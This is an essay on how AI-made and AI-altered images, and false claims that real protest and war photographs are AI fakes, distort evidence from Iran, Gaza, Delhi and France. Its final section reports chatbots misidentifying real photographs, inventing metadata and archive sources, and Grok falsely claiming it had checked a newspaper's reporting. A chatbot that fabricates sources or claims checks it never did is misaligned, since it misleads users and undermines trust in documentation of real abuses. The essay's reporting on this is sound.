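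It is hard to tell from an image alone whether AI retouched it or generated it. Alimardani thinks that AI retouching probably produced the smooth skin and other effects. The fact-checking site Snopes left the claim unrated because it couldn't tell whether the portraits had been altered with AI or ordinary editing software, or rule out that AI had generated them. Asking "Is it AI?" is also a poor way to find out whether Hemmati exists, since the answer could be "partly" even for a photograph of a real person. A monitoring group with her name, court and charge can say that she does exist. Photo editors on ordinary phones now routinely use AI, so "partly" will be the answer for more and more genuine portraits.

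A few months earlier, the same kind of editing had damaged the most famous image of the protests. At the end of December, someone high up in a Tehran building filmed a protester sitting in the road in front of security forces on motorbikes. The video spread quickly, and people compared it to the "Tank Man" photograph from Beijing in 1989 (The New Arab, *Video of protester defying police in Iran goes viral*, 2025). Stills from the video were blurry because the camera had zoomed in from far away. Somebody put one through a generative AI editing tool, which merged two of the officers into one.

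Alimardani told the story in On the Media's *An Internet Blackout Hides A Regime's Excesses*. After a Persian-language Israeli government account shared the edited still, people began calling the whole scene an Israeli conspiracy. This endangered protesters in custody, because interrogators were forcing some of them to confess to working for Israel.

Masud Piyahu filmed the video, however. On June 1 he said that he would enter prison the next day to begin a ten-year sentence, and that he had never denied filming the scene. His lawyers said he had posted the video on a private account and others had spread it, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Man 'Going To Prison' For Filming Tehran's Tiananmen Moment*. Imprisoning him for filming the scene is hard to reconcile with the claim that foreigners invented it.

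Israel's Foreign Ministry also posted a picture from Hamadan in which police sprayed two protesters directly with a hose. Misbar's *Altered and Misleading Footage Circulating From Iranian Protests* (2026) traced it to a real video that a BBC Persian journalist had shared on December 31. In the video, the protesters stand still before a water cannon, and nobody sprays them at close range. Misbar says in a heading that the ministry's account manipulated the picture, but the evidence shows only that the account posted it.

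An image of two people standing in front of a water cannon in Iran had been altered, which made the scene more dramatic and the protest easier to dismiss. Critics said they saw Hebrew insignia on the officers' uniforms, but Misbar saw gibberish. Al Bawaba reported the dispute under the headline *Israel uses AI propaganda to fuel protests in Iran*, although the two people really had stood there. The Atlantic's *How Doubt Became a Weapon in Iran* mentions that AI-generated images of real protest moments had already caused confusion about events in Turkey in 2025.

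### Tampered copies presented as proof

Whoever sharpened the Tehran still probably meant to help, but in other cases people seem to have altered a photograph to discredit it. In April 2024, a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza circulated with a third leg added to him. Alimardani and Rigot write that unknown people had altered it with AI, and that others shared it as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. Tal Hagin, an investigator who works from public sources, traced the picture to the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

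Viewers have learned that AI image generators make mistakes with limbs, so an added leg can make a real photograph look generated. Someone who sees only the altered copy is right to call it fake, but wrong to conclude that the man or his injury is invented. Nobody knows who made the alteration, so nobody can be sure it was sabotage. Software that merges two policemen might also add a leg by accident, and a hostile user might then have found the result useful.

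An Iranian case from December 30, 2025, is somewhat better evidence of planning, though it concerns sound. A video appeared to show that someone had dubbed chants in favour of Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah, over footage of a protest. The account that posted it claimed to belong to an exiled opposition group, the Mojahedin-e-Khalq. Pro-government accounts soon spread the accusation. Alimardani found that the account that made it was also the first to post the supposedly dubbed version. Alimardani concluded that the same people had manipulated the footage and made the accusation, and that the account was one of the false identities the Iranian government uses online. The order of the posts supports the first conclusion well, but the second relies on the government's past behaviour.

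The best way to show this kind of tampering is to compare the altered picture with an untouched earlier copy. Hagin was able to find one for Al Shifa. But a protester whose only copy was on a phone the police took has nothing to compare, and the altered version may be the only one anyone sees.

People can also use doctored images to discredit those who supply pictures. A human rights defender from Tigray, Ethiopia, identified by the pseudonym Almaz, told The De|Center in 2024 that opponents had edited pictures and videos to fabricate evidence against her. The war of 2020 to 2022 had left few people able to document abuses in Tigray, so discrediting one of them could cast doubt on many pictures.

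### A blanket and a cheering crowd

Saeed Ismail was 22 when the war displaced him from northern Gaza, and he went online to raise money to feed his family. Accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the English words embroidered on his blanket were garbled. Alimardani and Rigot explain that mass-produced textiles often carry misspelt English as decoration, in markets where few buyers read it. Ismail spent hours arguing that he was a real person. He was still raising money when Alimardani and Rigot wrote about him in July 2026. They don't say how anyone confirmed his identity, or how many potential donors the accusation put off.

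His accusers relied on garbled lettering, a clue that fact-checkers also use. It helped Misbar recognise the altered Hamadan picture, though Misbar also found the original video. It helped Full Fact recognise the blood-soaked street, but it misled people about Ismail's blanket. Garbled lettering is a reason to investigate further, and it becomes less useful as image generators get better at rendering text, because it will then more often be a factory misprint than a generator's error.

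Distrust of a picture's publisher, like an odd detail in the picture, can lead people to call it fake when it is real. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians queuing and cheering for food at a site run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an aid group with American and Israeli backing. Many viewers called it AI-generated, but Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, found no sign that it was. Alimardani and Rigot regard the video as propaganda meant to show that Palestinians welcomed the foundation, which human rights groups accuse of grave abuses, and they think viewers were right to distrust it. Those viewers reasonably suspected the message but wrongly concluded that the recording was fake.

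People have also dismissed real photographs by claiming they came from another country. EDMO's *The First AI War* reports that during the war of June 2025, some users said a picture of a corpse in rubble came from Syria, when it actually came from Tehran. This accusation doesn't involve AI, and it is often plausible because old and foreign footage circulates during every crisis. Misbar found that one such video, showing protesters destroying surveillance cameras, dated from 2022. In her essay for Global Voices, Almasi writes that after January, defenders of the Iranian government used whichever objection was available, calling footage fake, old or AI-generated while demanding impossible proof of each killing.

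### Denying the size of a crowd

On June 6, 2026, the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) held a protest at Jantar Mantar, a customary site for demonstrations in Delhi. Social media users called a photograph of a large crowd there AI-generated and implied that the organisers needed a fake because few people had come. The picture apparently had no oddity they could cite, unlike the blanket or the eight portraits. They simply denied that it was real, as Trump had done with photographs of Kamala Harris's rallies two years before.

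The Quint, an Indian news site with a fact-checking desk, used a reverse image search to look for earlier copies of the photograph. It found the picture in *The Hindu*'s report on the protest, credited to Shashi Shekhar Kashyap. The Quint then ran the picture through two detectors, which estimated the likelihood of AI generation at 0% and 1%.

The Quint took the scores as confirmation, but the photo credit is much stronger evidence because it names a person whom anyone can question and a newspaper that would suffer if he had lied. A patient forger can also get a low detector score. Neither the scores nor the credit can establish how many people came, since a low camera and a tight frame can make a few hundred people look like a huge crowd. Users who thought turnout was poor could have accepted the photograph as real and disputed the size of the crowd instead. A second picture, taken from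 above, would have supported their argument better than an accusation of AI.

Government supporters face this accusation too. In February 2026 Fars, a news agency affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published video of a pro-government rally in the western province of Ilam. Users on X called it doctored, citing Grok, the platform's chatbot. Fars blamed "hostile movements", according to The New Region's *IRGC-affiliated media denies alleged doctoring of pro-Iranian gov’t protest video* (2026). Neither Fars's denial nor Grok's answer is good evidence, and the rally may well have been real. After the American strike on a school in Minab, opposition accounts called an authentic photograph of the children's graves AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot are right that the accusation has no fixed political side. Still, a state that loses such an argument has more power to respond than Saeed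 Ismail did, because it controls television channels and prisons and he had only his own account.

### Shutdowns, searches and missing pictures

Nearly every successful rebuttal so far has relied on other pictures, and governments can reduce the number available by cutting internet access. Iran did so briefly in 2009, the year video of Neda Agha-Soltan dying spread around the world, and for almost a week in 2019. The shutdown in January 2026 was so thorough that Alimardani describes the satellite internet service Starlink as the only way to get documentation out of the country. Starlink receivers are expensive, though travellers could presumably also carry some documentation out. The head of one large internet provider lost his job after taking two hours longer than the others to disconnect his customers.

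A shutdown also affects whose pictures get out. During the blackout, Iranian state television kept broadcasting and showed government supporters rallying towards Enghelab Square in Tehran. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, warned that the restrictions were shaping which images reached audiences inside and outside Iran. People abroad could still post fakes. Chopra (2026) reports in *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* that by mid-January the monitoring company NewsGuard had counted seven synthetic protest videos from both sides, with about 3.5 million views in total.

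The credibility formula that Darapaneni and colleagues use can show how a shutdown affects the pictures that still get through. Suppose that 900 authentic pictures of a protest and 100 synthetic ones would normally circulate, all unsigned. If a shutdown stops 800 of the authentic pictures and none of the fakes, the synthetic share rises from a tenth to a half. With a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of authentic pictures, the credibility of a picture that passes falls from 0.99 to 0.90. If forgers test their work until the detector catches none of it, credibility falls from 0.90 to 0.49. In both cases, the shutdown makes the remaining photographs less believable even though the government has not forged or denounced any of them.

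Fear affects what people photograph and whether they take pictures at all. People in Shiraz sent WITNESS photographs of blood pooled on a pavement. The photographers couldn't risk raising their phones, so every frame showed only the ground, without the walls, signs and skylines that checkers use to locate a scene. A woman in Tehran watched cleaning crews wash blood off the streets of her neighbourhood and took no pictures. Guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had protest footage.

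The penalties have grown since. In November 2026 rights groups said an Iranian court had sentenced Sevda Ebrahimi, 32, to death. CBS News' *Iranian woman sentenced to death after sharing photo of missile impact site* reports that the authorities accuse her of sharing an image of a military site with media abroad. Her case concerns a war photograph, but people in Iran who consider sending protest photographs to foreign newsrooms will have heard about such sentences.

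Anonymity protects people who photograph or film repression in Iran, but it also weakens their evidence, which sceptics can use against them. Vahid Online says he can't verify everything he publishes. When Eurovision News Spotlight asked him about the twelve Kahrizak videos, he said the sender had received them from a friend. It remained unclear whether the friend had filmed them.

### Does an interval of doubt do the damage?

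Fact-checkers caught most of these falsehoods, but Alimardani and Rigot think this matters less than it seems, because a lie made with AI only has to create "an interval of doubt". During that interval, people hear that a massacre was staged or that a grieving mother is an actor. They argue that this suspicion remains after the correction comes, so the denial succeeds even though it has been disproved.

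People can dismiss a real photograph as fake before a correction reaches them. How long the correction takes depends mainly on whether an earlier copy or a knowledgeable witness is available. Anyone who doubted the Delhi photograph could have found it in *The Hindu* in a minute or two. Iran Human Rights vouched for the eight women about a day after Trump's post, but how their portraits had been edited remained unclear. The altered copy of the picture of the man at Al Shifa still reaches people who have never heard of Hagin, so the correction remains incomplete. The questions about the Shiraz photographs may never be firmly answered.

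The damage may not last once an accusation of fakery has been answered. In the Kahrizak case, which is the best documented, such accusations evidently didn't stop investigators, journalists or diplomats from believing that the killings took place. The US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) had confirmed 544 deaths when the first videos appeared. By late April it had confirmed more than 6,700 and was investigating another 11,744 cases. It later published a 1,350-page record of the crackdown with the victims' names. According to Almasi, the UN Human Rights Council called the violence unprecedented in scope.

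Alimardani and Rigot could reply that they mean ordinary viewers, who don't read 1,350-page reports. In an example from Alimardani's article on the eight women, Yakoby reposted authentic footage of Iranian casualties in April, and someone replied that AI and manipulated headlines had "made me question everything". But the same person also opposed American involvement in the Middle East, and may have been glad of a reason to ignore the footage. Even a thousand such replies wouldn't show whether the writers doubted the footage or wanted to ignore it, without evidence of what they thought before.

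The argument also risks becoming impossible to refute if it counts even rejected accusations as successes because they left some doubt. A testable version would predict, for instance, that people who see an authentic photograph called fake and then see it verified will trust it less than people who never saw the accusation. Nobody compared such groups in Iran, Gaza or Delhi.

Alimardani makes a more practical claim, that the controversy around the collage drew attention away from Hemmati's death sentence and made all eight women harder to defend. That may be right, but the collage also led fact-checkers in several countries to publish the women's names and the real state of their cases, which few foreigners had known. A week later, Euronews was still explaining the cases in *What do we know about the viral claims of Iranian protesters* (Paternoster, 2026). Nothing suggests that foreign opinion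 about the photographs influenced Iranian courts, which went on condemning women from the January protests. In August, a court sentenced Leila Abolhassani, a 43-year-old mother of two who wasn't in the collage, to death for "waging war against God", a source told Iran International (*Iran sentences woman detained during January protests to death*, 2026).

The cases also don't show how common such dismissals are. Alimardani and Rigot write that instances in Gaza from 2023 on number in the hundreds. That would be alarming if a few thousand authentic pictures had circulated, but much less so if millions had, and nobody has counted the pictures that went unchallenged. Fact-checkers choose accusations that have already spread, so their files overstate how far a typical accusation spreads. Many of the accounts also come from a small group of people. Most of what is publicly known about the third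 leg and the blanket comes from a few sentences in one essay, whose co-author works for an organisation that exists to defend this sort of evidence. That is no reason to disbelieve the two accounts, but they are weaker evidence of a trend than they would be if they came from unconnected reporters.

The known cases also understate the problem, because a photograph can be counted as wrongly called fake only after somebody has shown that it is authentic. The Kahrizak case qualified because the site had distinctive walls, there were dozens of witnesses, and state television visited. A picture of blood on an unidentifiable pavement, sent by someone afraid to give a name, may be just as authentic, but if people dismiss it, fact-checkers cannot show that they were wrong.

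## Synthetic pictures of protests and of the past

People who dismiss a real protest photograph as AI-made can point to many pictures that really are. Many of the documented fakes are based on something real, such as an old photograph, a rumour or an actual event. Some have got into news agencies' databases and the search results that people use to check pictures.

### The French protests of October 2026

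On October 17, 2026, large protests over school conditions and funding took place across France, and some ended in looting and clashes with police. Within days, pictures of a rioter in a Pink Panther costume had millions of views. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced three of them to authentic photographs of other events. Somebody had used AI to insert the Panther into a photograph of protests in Armenia in 2015 and another of protests in Greece in 2010. The third picture shows riot police carrying the Panther away, but in the original they are carrying a person in black on the Champs-Élysées on May 31, 2025, while football supporters celebrated Paris Saint-Germain's Champions League victory.

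A fake that borrows from photographs can include real streets and real policemen, but an image search may turn up the original. When a generator builds a scene entirely from a written description, there is no original to find.

The people who made the Panther pictures may not have meant to deceive anyone. BBC Verify found that the stills came from an Instagram account devoted to AI art of cartoon characters in imaginary riots, according to *真相来了*, a fact-check for China's state broadcaster (李, 2026). The first person to post a video of the Panther described it as "a purely artistic and poetic expression." Lead Stories found that two days later an X account was presenting the Panther as a star of the Paris riots, without the disclaimer. The costume alone was no reason to doubt the pictures, since real protesters had dressed as Captain America and Superman.

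Another fake illustrated a rumour. On the evening of October 17, Dominique Rizet, a police and justice consultant for the news channel BFMTV, told viewers he had just read a police message about attackers who had robbed an 80-year-old couple and left them almost naked in the Place de la République. Another *Fact Check* from Lead Stories (2026) notes that Rizet didn't claim to have seen this himself. The same day, an Israeli account posted a picture of an elderly couple in their underwear, but placed them near the presidential palace, in a different part of Paris. Summers's *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake* reports that the picture carried an AI flag when it first appeared, and that the account's operator confirmed to the BBC that it was AI-generated. Others reshared it without the flag, and one popular account described it as a photograph of police helping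 the couple.

The Paris prosecutor's office had received no report of an elderly couple being attacked and robbed. That is better evidence about whether the robbery happened than anything in the image, since a synthetic picture can depict a real event.

The most elaborate of the French fakes targeted a real woman, who appears in a genuine video from the protests arguing with a crowd outside a damaged supermarket. A third Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026) describes a post that paired a still from this video with a picture in which she seems to hold a sign saying "Refugees welcome here." She carried no sign in the video. The picture with the sign was an AI-altered version of a photograph from June 17, 2016, when demonstrators near the French embassy in London protested against France's refusal to admit an aid convoy for migrants in Calais. The original shows a different woman in the same blue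 sweater, surrounded by the same signs.

People had made much the same point without AI. During the French riots of 2023, a post paired a photograph of a refugee banner with a Reuters picture of burning vehicles, as if both were taken in France. Full Fact's *Picture of refugee banner wasn't taken in France* traced the banner to a 2015 demonstration in Brussels. In 2023, people who wanted to mock supporters of refugees had to use an anonymous crowd in the wrong country, but by 2026 they could attribute the opinion to an identifiable person who, as far as the evidence shows, had never expressed it.

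Other pictures also misrepresented the protesters. Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) identified one as synthetic. It linked them to a cause that had nothing to do with schools. Another mocked the students by showing a girl with a placard full of spelling mistakes. Loupia (2026), in *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées*, writes that the girl never marched, and that elected politicians and a police union shared AI images of the protests without checking them. Such pictures can harm a movement even if nobody doubts its real photographs.

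Nobody has counted what share of the false pictures from France was synthetic. In *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, Lee and Summers found AI-made and old footage circulating together. One old video they describe showed protesters storming the offices of the Paris stock exchange. A French journalist had filmed it in April 2023, during protests against a pension reform.

### Fakes of things that did happen

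In March 2025 the Turkish fitness influencer Hasan Taskan dressed as Pikachu, the yellow Pokémon character, at a demonstration in Antalya against the arrest of Istanbul's mayor. Several people filmed him running from the police. A synthetic still of the scene also spread, with garbled lettering on the police jackets and Pikachu floating above the ground. PetaPixel's *No, This Photo of Pikachu Running Away From the Police Isn't Real* reports that the still received more than 200,000 likes when the Instagram page History Reported posted it in 2026, and that one commenter called it "the best pic of 2026."

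History Reported had posted a genuine video alongside the synthetic still, which probably made the still more convincing. People who believed it were mostly right, because a man in a Pikachu costume did run from the police in Antalya. But the still is not evidence of how many officers chased him, how close they came or whether they used water cannon, and those details matter to anyone who wants to know how the police behaved.

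The synthetic videos from Iran in January 2026 were harder to compare with real footage, because the government had cut off the internet. One of the seven that NewsGuard counted showed women smashing a vehicle of the Basij, a paramilitary force helping to suppress the protests. A single post of it drew nearly 720,000 views, about a fifth of the total for all seven. Another showed a protester renaming a street after President Trump. Government supporters shared videos of invented counter-demonstrations. NewsGuard's analyst Ines Chomnalez told Chopra that foreign users were using video generators to promote their own versions of events while real news could not get out. Users also passed off real footage from Greece and Nepal as Iranian. NewsGuard may have missed other synthetic videos, and the view counts don't measure how many people believed the ones it found.

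### How fakes pass through newsrooms

A credit from an established news organisation is normally a reason to trust a picture, as it was for the photograph of the Delhi crowd. In 2026 a series of pictures from Iran showed that such a credit can mislead. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) describe the case in *Fact check*, written for DW, one of the outlets that were fooled.

In early March ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, removed about 1,000 photographs of Iran from its database because it suspected that AI had manipulated some of them. The Dutch broadcaster RTL found that it had published three such pictures, and the German magazine *Der Spiegel* admitted using one. All of them came from the Iranian agency SalamPix, which had supplied its pictures to Abaca Press in France. Abaca distributed them to other agencies, and *Der Spiegel* got its picture through three German ones, dpa Picture Alliance,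 ddp and Imago. All three had the same supplier, so the picture's presence at several respected agencies was weaker evidence of its authenticity than an editor might well have assumed.

One SalamPix picture shows a man in black holding a gun. Its caption said Iranian security forces were "opening fire to suppress protesters" in Tehran on January 8, 2026. DW's journalists noticed that the man's shoes don't match and that part of his right hand is missing. Security forces were killing protesters at that time, which made the caption plausible, but the picture is not evidence of any of those killings. Another picture, supposedly of clashes in Mahabad in November 2022, has the deformed hands typical of image generators in that period. If SalamPix distributed it at the time, it went unnoticed for more than three years.

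Newsrooms rely on agencies partly because they can't check every picture themselves. German law generally allows them to trust material from the agencies they work with, a principle known as "agency privilege." DW has received an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day since the start of 2026. Spending ten seconds on each would take about 49 people an eight-hour shift, and ten seconds may not be enough to notice a detail such as odd shoes. It makes more sense for the first agency in the chain to check its supplier, which requires knowing who took the pictures and seeing the original files. Abaca Press either didn't do this or didn't do it well enough.

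The clean-up probably also removed some real photographs of Iran. ANP suspected only some of the pictures it removed, and many agencies blocked SalamPix entirely or told their clients to delete its work. This was sensible because they could no longer trust the supplier, but any honest photographer who had sold pictures through SalamPix lost an outlet.

News outlets sometimes publish fakes that did not come from an agency. In September 2025 several Indian outlets, including the *Free Press Journal*, illustrated their reports on a London protest organised by the activist Tommy Robinson with a picture that was probably AI-made. The fact-checking project Annie Lab (2025) noticed that a structure in the background closely resembled the Arc de Triomphe, which is in Paris.

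This makes the picture harder to check later. The kind of search that confirmed the Delhi photograph was real could also have found the false picture of a London crowd in the *Free Press Journal*. A picture's appearance in a newspaper is weak evidence that it is real if the newspaper took it from social media or can't name the photographer.

### Invented pictures of the past

Archives hold prints and negatives that predate image generators, but many people see historical photographs mainly on social media, where synthetic ones appear beside them. In January 2026, memorials at several former Nazi concentration camps, archives and museums published an appeal to the platforms about this. Gedenkstätten Hamburg's *Open letter* (2026) describes invented scenes, such as reunions between prisoners and their liberators, or children crying behind barbed wire. Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site's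 *Open letter* (2026) reproduces one such scene from a Facebook post titled "The Blanket of Strangers."

The signatories think much of this material comes from "content farms," which post whatever brings in clicks and advertising money. Others post such pictures to blur the facts or to reverse the roles of victim and perpetrator. The institutions also warn that social media users "increasingly question even authentic historical documents." They are well placed to notice such a change, but the letter contains no figures and no example of somebody rejecting a real document because of these pictures, so the claim is best read as an informed warning. Still, even a well-meant picture of an invented scene in Dachau gives a Holocaust denier a fake to expose, much as the synthetic morgue picture helped supporters of the Iranian government.

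The letter asks platforms to look for such content themselves rather than wait for complaints, to let users report it as misinformation, and to work with memorials on detecting it. It also asks them to label all AI-made content and to stop paying accounts that distort history. Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, supported labelling the images, removing them when necessary and preventing people from making money from them, according to the Daily Tribune's *AI slop presents revisionist Holocaust take* (2026). Cutting off the money should discourage content farms, but probably not people whose aim is to rewrite history. As the French cases showed, a disclaimer in a caption disappears when someone saves the picture and posts it again. The Hamburg memorials' appeal puts its warning inside the image, a synthetic picture of a camp prisoner with the words "Fake AI images distort history"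 in a box across it, so a copy keeps the warning unless someone removes it.

The media scholar Roland Meyer told DW's *Fact check* (2026) that generators seem to offer a way to fill gaps in the historical record, which he called "a deceptive promise." They mostly reproduce the clichés people already have about the past. DW's examples include a video of ancient Pompeii and supposed security-camera footage of the Chernobyl explosion in 1986. The Chernobyl fake is much more dangerous because video cameras existed in 1986, while hardly anyone will believe they existed in ancient Pompeii. By the same reasoning, a fake "newly discovered" film of a civil rights march in 1965 would be easy to believe.

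### A borrowed caption and a colourised classroom

In June 2026 a synthetic picture of a woman carrying a man in colonial dress on her back spread on social media. Posts described it as a Bengali woman carrying a British merchant in 1903. One user on X added, "People who did this are trying to lecture us about humanity." Sarah Thompson of Lead Stories reports in *Fact Check* that the man's hands are malformed, his lace-up shoes have no laces, and OpenAI's checking tool found a watermark from the company's software.

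Thompson searched for the image itself and found nothing earlier than June 2026, which is suspicious for such a memorable photograph supposedly from 1903. A search for the words of the caption led to a real photograph of a woman carrying a man on her back, which had been on Wikimedia Commons since 2013. Whoever posted the fake had attached an existing caption to it. Someone who searched for the caption and skimmed the results could easily have concluded that the fake was well documented.

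The real photograph's caption was already unreliable. Wikimedia describes the woman as Sikkimese and the man as a British merchant. An Instagram user who apologised for posting the fake said that the real picture showed a Burmese woman and a French colonialist, but a 2021 article by the website Fake History Hunter is titled "Not a French colonial administrator being carried." The fake has now attached the disputed caption to a second image. It also hurt the critics of colonial rule who circulated it, because anyone can discredit it and a real photograph was available.

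Software can also alter an old photograph rather than replace it. In August 2026 an X user posted a colour version of a 1944 photograph of English schoolchildren praying before their morning milk. The original, in the archives of the Imperial War Museums, is black and white and shows Fen Ditton Junior School in Cambridgeshire. Thompson compared the two in another *Fact Check* and found that the software had turned an assortment of cups into identical white ones with a rolled edge, like modern paper cups. It had also invented clear features for children in the back row whose faces are blurred and overexposed in the original.

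The detector Sightengine rated the colour version 99% likely to be AI-generated. AI had redrawn parts of the picture, but the museums' original and seven other photographs in the same series on the village school show that the scene was real.

The same thing could happen to famous photographs of protest movements. None of these cases involves someone calling Bill Hudson's picture from Birmingham or Sam Nzima's from Soweto AI-made, but that is weak evidence of how often it happens, because fact-checkers mostly examine whatever is spreading at the time. It would be hard to keep claiming that either picture is fake, since newspapers printed both decades before image generators existed. But suppose someone sharpens and colourises the Soweto photograph, and a stranger runs that copy through an AI detector and gets a score of 99%. The stranger would have an honest reason to doubt the picture and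 might never look for the 1976 front page.

### Campaigners who generate their own pictures

Charities and human rights groups make synthetic pictures too. David Girling and Deborah Adesina of the University of East Anglia studied 171 AI-generated images from 17 organisations and more than 400 public comments on them. *Artificial authenticity*, a summary by Bond, the British network of development charities, says the organisations properly disclosed the use of AI for 85% of the images. Even so, fewer than one in five comments engaged with the cause. In the rest, people argued over whether the images were real or criticised their technical quality.

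This suggests that disclosing the use of AI doesn't stop it from becoming the subject of the conversation. But 400 comments on 171 images is not many, and people who comment may differ from those who donate without commenting. Comments under ordinary charity photographs might also be off topic. The study didn't measure donations, so experiments would be needed to test whether the images reduced support for the charities.

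The disclosure figure probably also overstates how often charities disclose their use of AI images, because researchers can count only the images they recognise as AI-made, and labelled images are the easiest to recognise. Bracegirdle (2026), in *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven't Told Anyone*, asked charity communications teams about their practice and found that smaller organisations in particular used such images regularly. A survey by The Saltways, the charity film company that Bracegirdle founded, found that 16.4% of charities used AI-generated images, according to Charity Digital.

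Girling and Adesina also object to what the images show. Poverty was the main theme of 51 images, and Civil Society's *Rise in AI 'poverty porn' hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026) quotes their complaint that charities were recreating "harmful tropes associated with poverty, race and vulnerability." GB News' *Charities 'damaging public trust' relying on artificial intelligence* reports that human rights were the theme of 32 and that nearly 70% of all the images imitated photographs.

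Bond accepts that AI images can make ethical sense when photographing survivors of conflict, abuse or displacement might endanger or retraumatise them. This is a good argument, and it applies to protesters too, since police can use a photograph to find the people in it. But many donors still care more about a picture's authenticity than about the privacy of the person it shows.

In 2023, Amnesty International published AI-made pictures of police violence to mark the anniversary of Colombia's 2021 protests. It said it wanted to protect demonstrators from reprisals, but it withdrew the pictures after photojournalists objected. The violence had really happened, and the synthetic pictures risked making a well-supported accusation look invented. Bond advises charities to avoid photographic realism and use illustrations or clearly stylised images, which audiences tend to receive better. A drawing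 of a policeman beating a demonstrator would have protected the demonstrator just as well without being mistaken for a photograph.

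## Chatbots and detection tools that misjudge real photographs

Real and synthetic pictures of the same events now circulate together, and many people use a chatbot or a detection website to tell them apart. These tools are sometimes wrong about real photographs. Their mistakes can persuade people who would not believe an unsupported accusation, because the answer looks like the result of a check. Several of the best-documented mistakes concern war photographs, but people use the same tools on pictures of protests.

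### The graves at Minab

On February 28, 2026, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Alimardani and Rigot attribute it to the United States. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. On March 2 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of the graves.

When people asked the chatbots Gemini and Grok about the photograph, both wrongly identified it as a picture of an earlier disaster, according to the AI Incident Database's *Minab Hermud Cemetery*. Gemini placed it in Turkey and Grok in Indonesia. Researchers used satellite images and other visual evidence to confirm that the graves were in Minab.

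Shashank Shekhar Jha, an Indian lawyer who supports the governing party, also wrote that the picture showed "Indonesia during Covid". He was answering an opposition politician who had shared it, and more than 600,000 people saw his post. It is unclear whether he had asked a chatbot. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News ran a reverse image search, which led to Araghchi's post and to a copy that Reuters had published on March 2. Reuters credited the picture to Iranian sources, so its publication of the picture was weaker evidence than it might seem. Better evidence came from four more pictures of the burial site that Iran's embassy in India had posted. Alt News matched one of them to the Google Maps view of Minab's cemetery.

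A map can show where the graves are, but not when they were dug or for whom. Other evidence helps with that, such as satellite images that Full Fact said showed several strikes and burn marks around a school in the city. Full Fact was checking a different, synthetic picture of the burial, in which several shrouds carried the same portrait. The account that posted the earliest known copy said it had shared the picture "symbolically". As with the morgue pictures from Tehran, a fake was circulating alongside the real photograph.

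DW found that Grok had also wrongly linked footage of the damaged school to the 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, although video from Peshawar looks entirely different.

### Why a chatbot can invent a source

A chatbot that accepts pictures converts the image into numbers and produces words that are likely to follow from those numbers and the user's question. It can describe a field of open graves this way, but to name the cemetery it needs a record of that particular photograph, and a model trained months ago has none for a picture taken yesterday. Many chatbots can search the web but don't always do so, and a search may bring up articles about similar-looking pictures. The chatbot often produces a plausible caption for that kind of picture, which would explain why the wrong answers about Minab named heavily photographed events, such as the burials of the pandemic and the Peshawar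 attack.

On July 26, 2025, Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press photographed a girl pleading for food in a crowd in Gaza City. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) describes how Grok told users that the girl was a Yazidi fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in August 2014. Grok credited the picture to the Reuters photographer Rodi Said and cited "multiple fact-checks". On July 28, after users objected, it gave the correct photographer and date, but the next day it again dated the picture to 2014. A correction in one conversation doesn't retrain the model, so the next person to ask may get the same wrong answer.

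Said did photograph Yazidi refugees in 2014, including a girl of about the same age. Someone who looked him up would have found that both he and the event were real, and might have checked no further. AAP FactCheck, the Australian service Dirga wrote for, compared the pictures and found no match among those from 2014. It also found other photographs of the same girl that Hana had taken on the same day.

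Adam Berry, an AI researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, suspected that Grok's standing instructions contributed to its mistake, because they told it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. But ChatGPT, which has different instructions, has made much the same mistake. Berry also suggested that a chatbot can reproduce the phrases of a fact-check without having done one, which would explain both mistakes.

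ChatGPT misidentified two photographs of National Guard troops whom President Trump had sent to Los Angeles during the protests against immigration raids in June 2025. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted the photographs, which showed the troops sleeping on floors, on June 9. *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025) reports that ChatGPT placed them at Kabul airport during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. The chatbot gave a title, a capture date of August 19, 2021, supposedly from the metadata, and a publication date in a US military image archive. PolitiFact, which published the article, searched the archive for those days and found neither photograph.

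The woman who had posted ChatGPT's answer had only wondered why such recent pictures were so grainy. She soon withdrew it, after a reverse image search led her to the *San Francisco Chronicle*, which had published the pictures on June 9. By then other people were using the claim about Afghanistan to attack Newsom.

Grok also said that the photographs came from Afghanistan. When a user pointed to the *Chronicle*, it replied, "I checked the San Francisco Chronicle's claims", and said the troops had been photographed at the US Capitol in 2021, according to a WIRED excerpt in beSpacific's *AI Chatbots Are Making LA Protest Disinformation Worse*. Grok's statement that it checked the claims is not evidence that it did so.

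There was less public evidence for the Los Angeles photographs than for Hana's. The *Chronicle* got them from an unnamed source involved in the deployment and did not identify the building. PolitiFact could add only that it found no copy from before June 9. This is still far better evidence than metadata nobody can find. Tal Hagin, who traced the altered picture from Al Shifa Hospital, advised PolitiFact's readers to open the sources a chatbot cites instead of trusting its summary, but in this case there would have been no source to open.

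### What a watermark check can establish

A watermark check doesn't depend on how a picture looks. As the generator creates an image, Google's SynthID makes tiny changes to the pixels that people can't see but matching software can recognise. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its own images in 2026, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). But Gemini recognises only the watermarks from Google's tools, and OpenAI's public checker recognises only those from OpenAI's, so a careful user has to try both. Neither will identify a picture from a generator that adds no such watermark.

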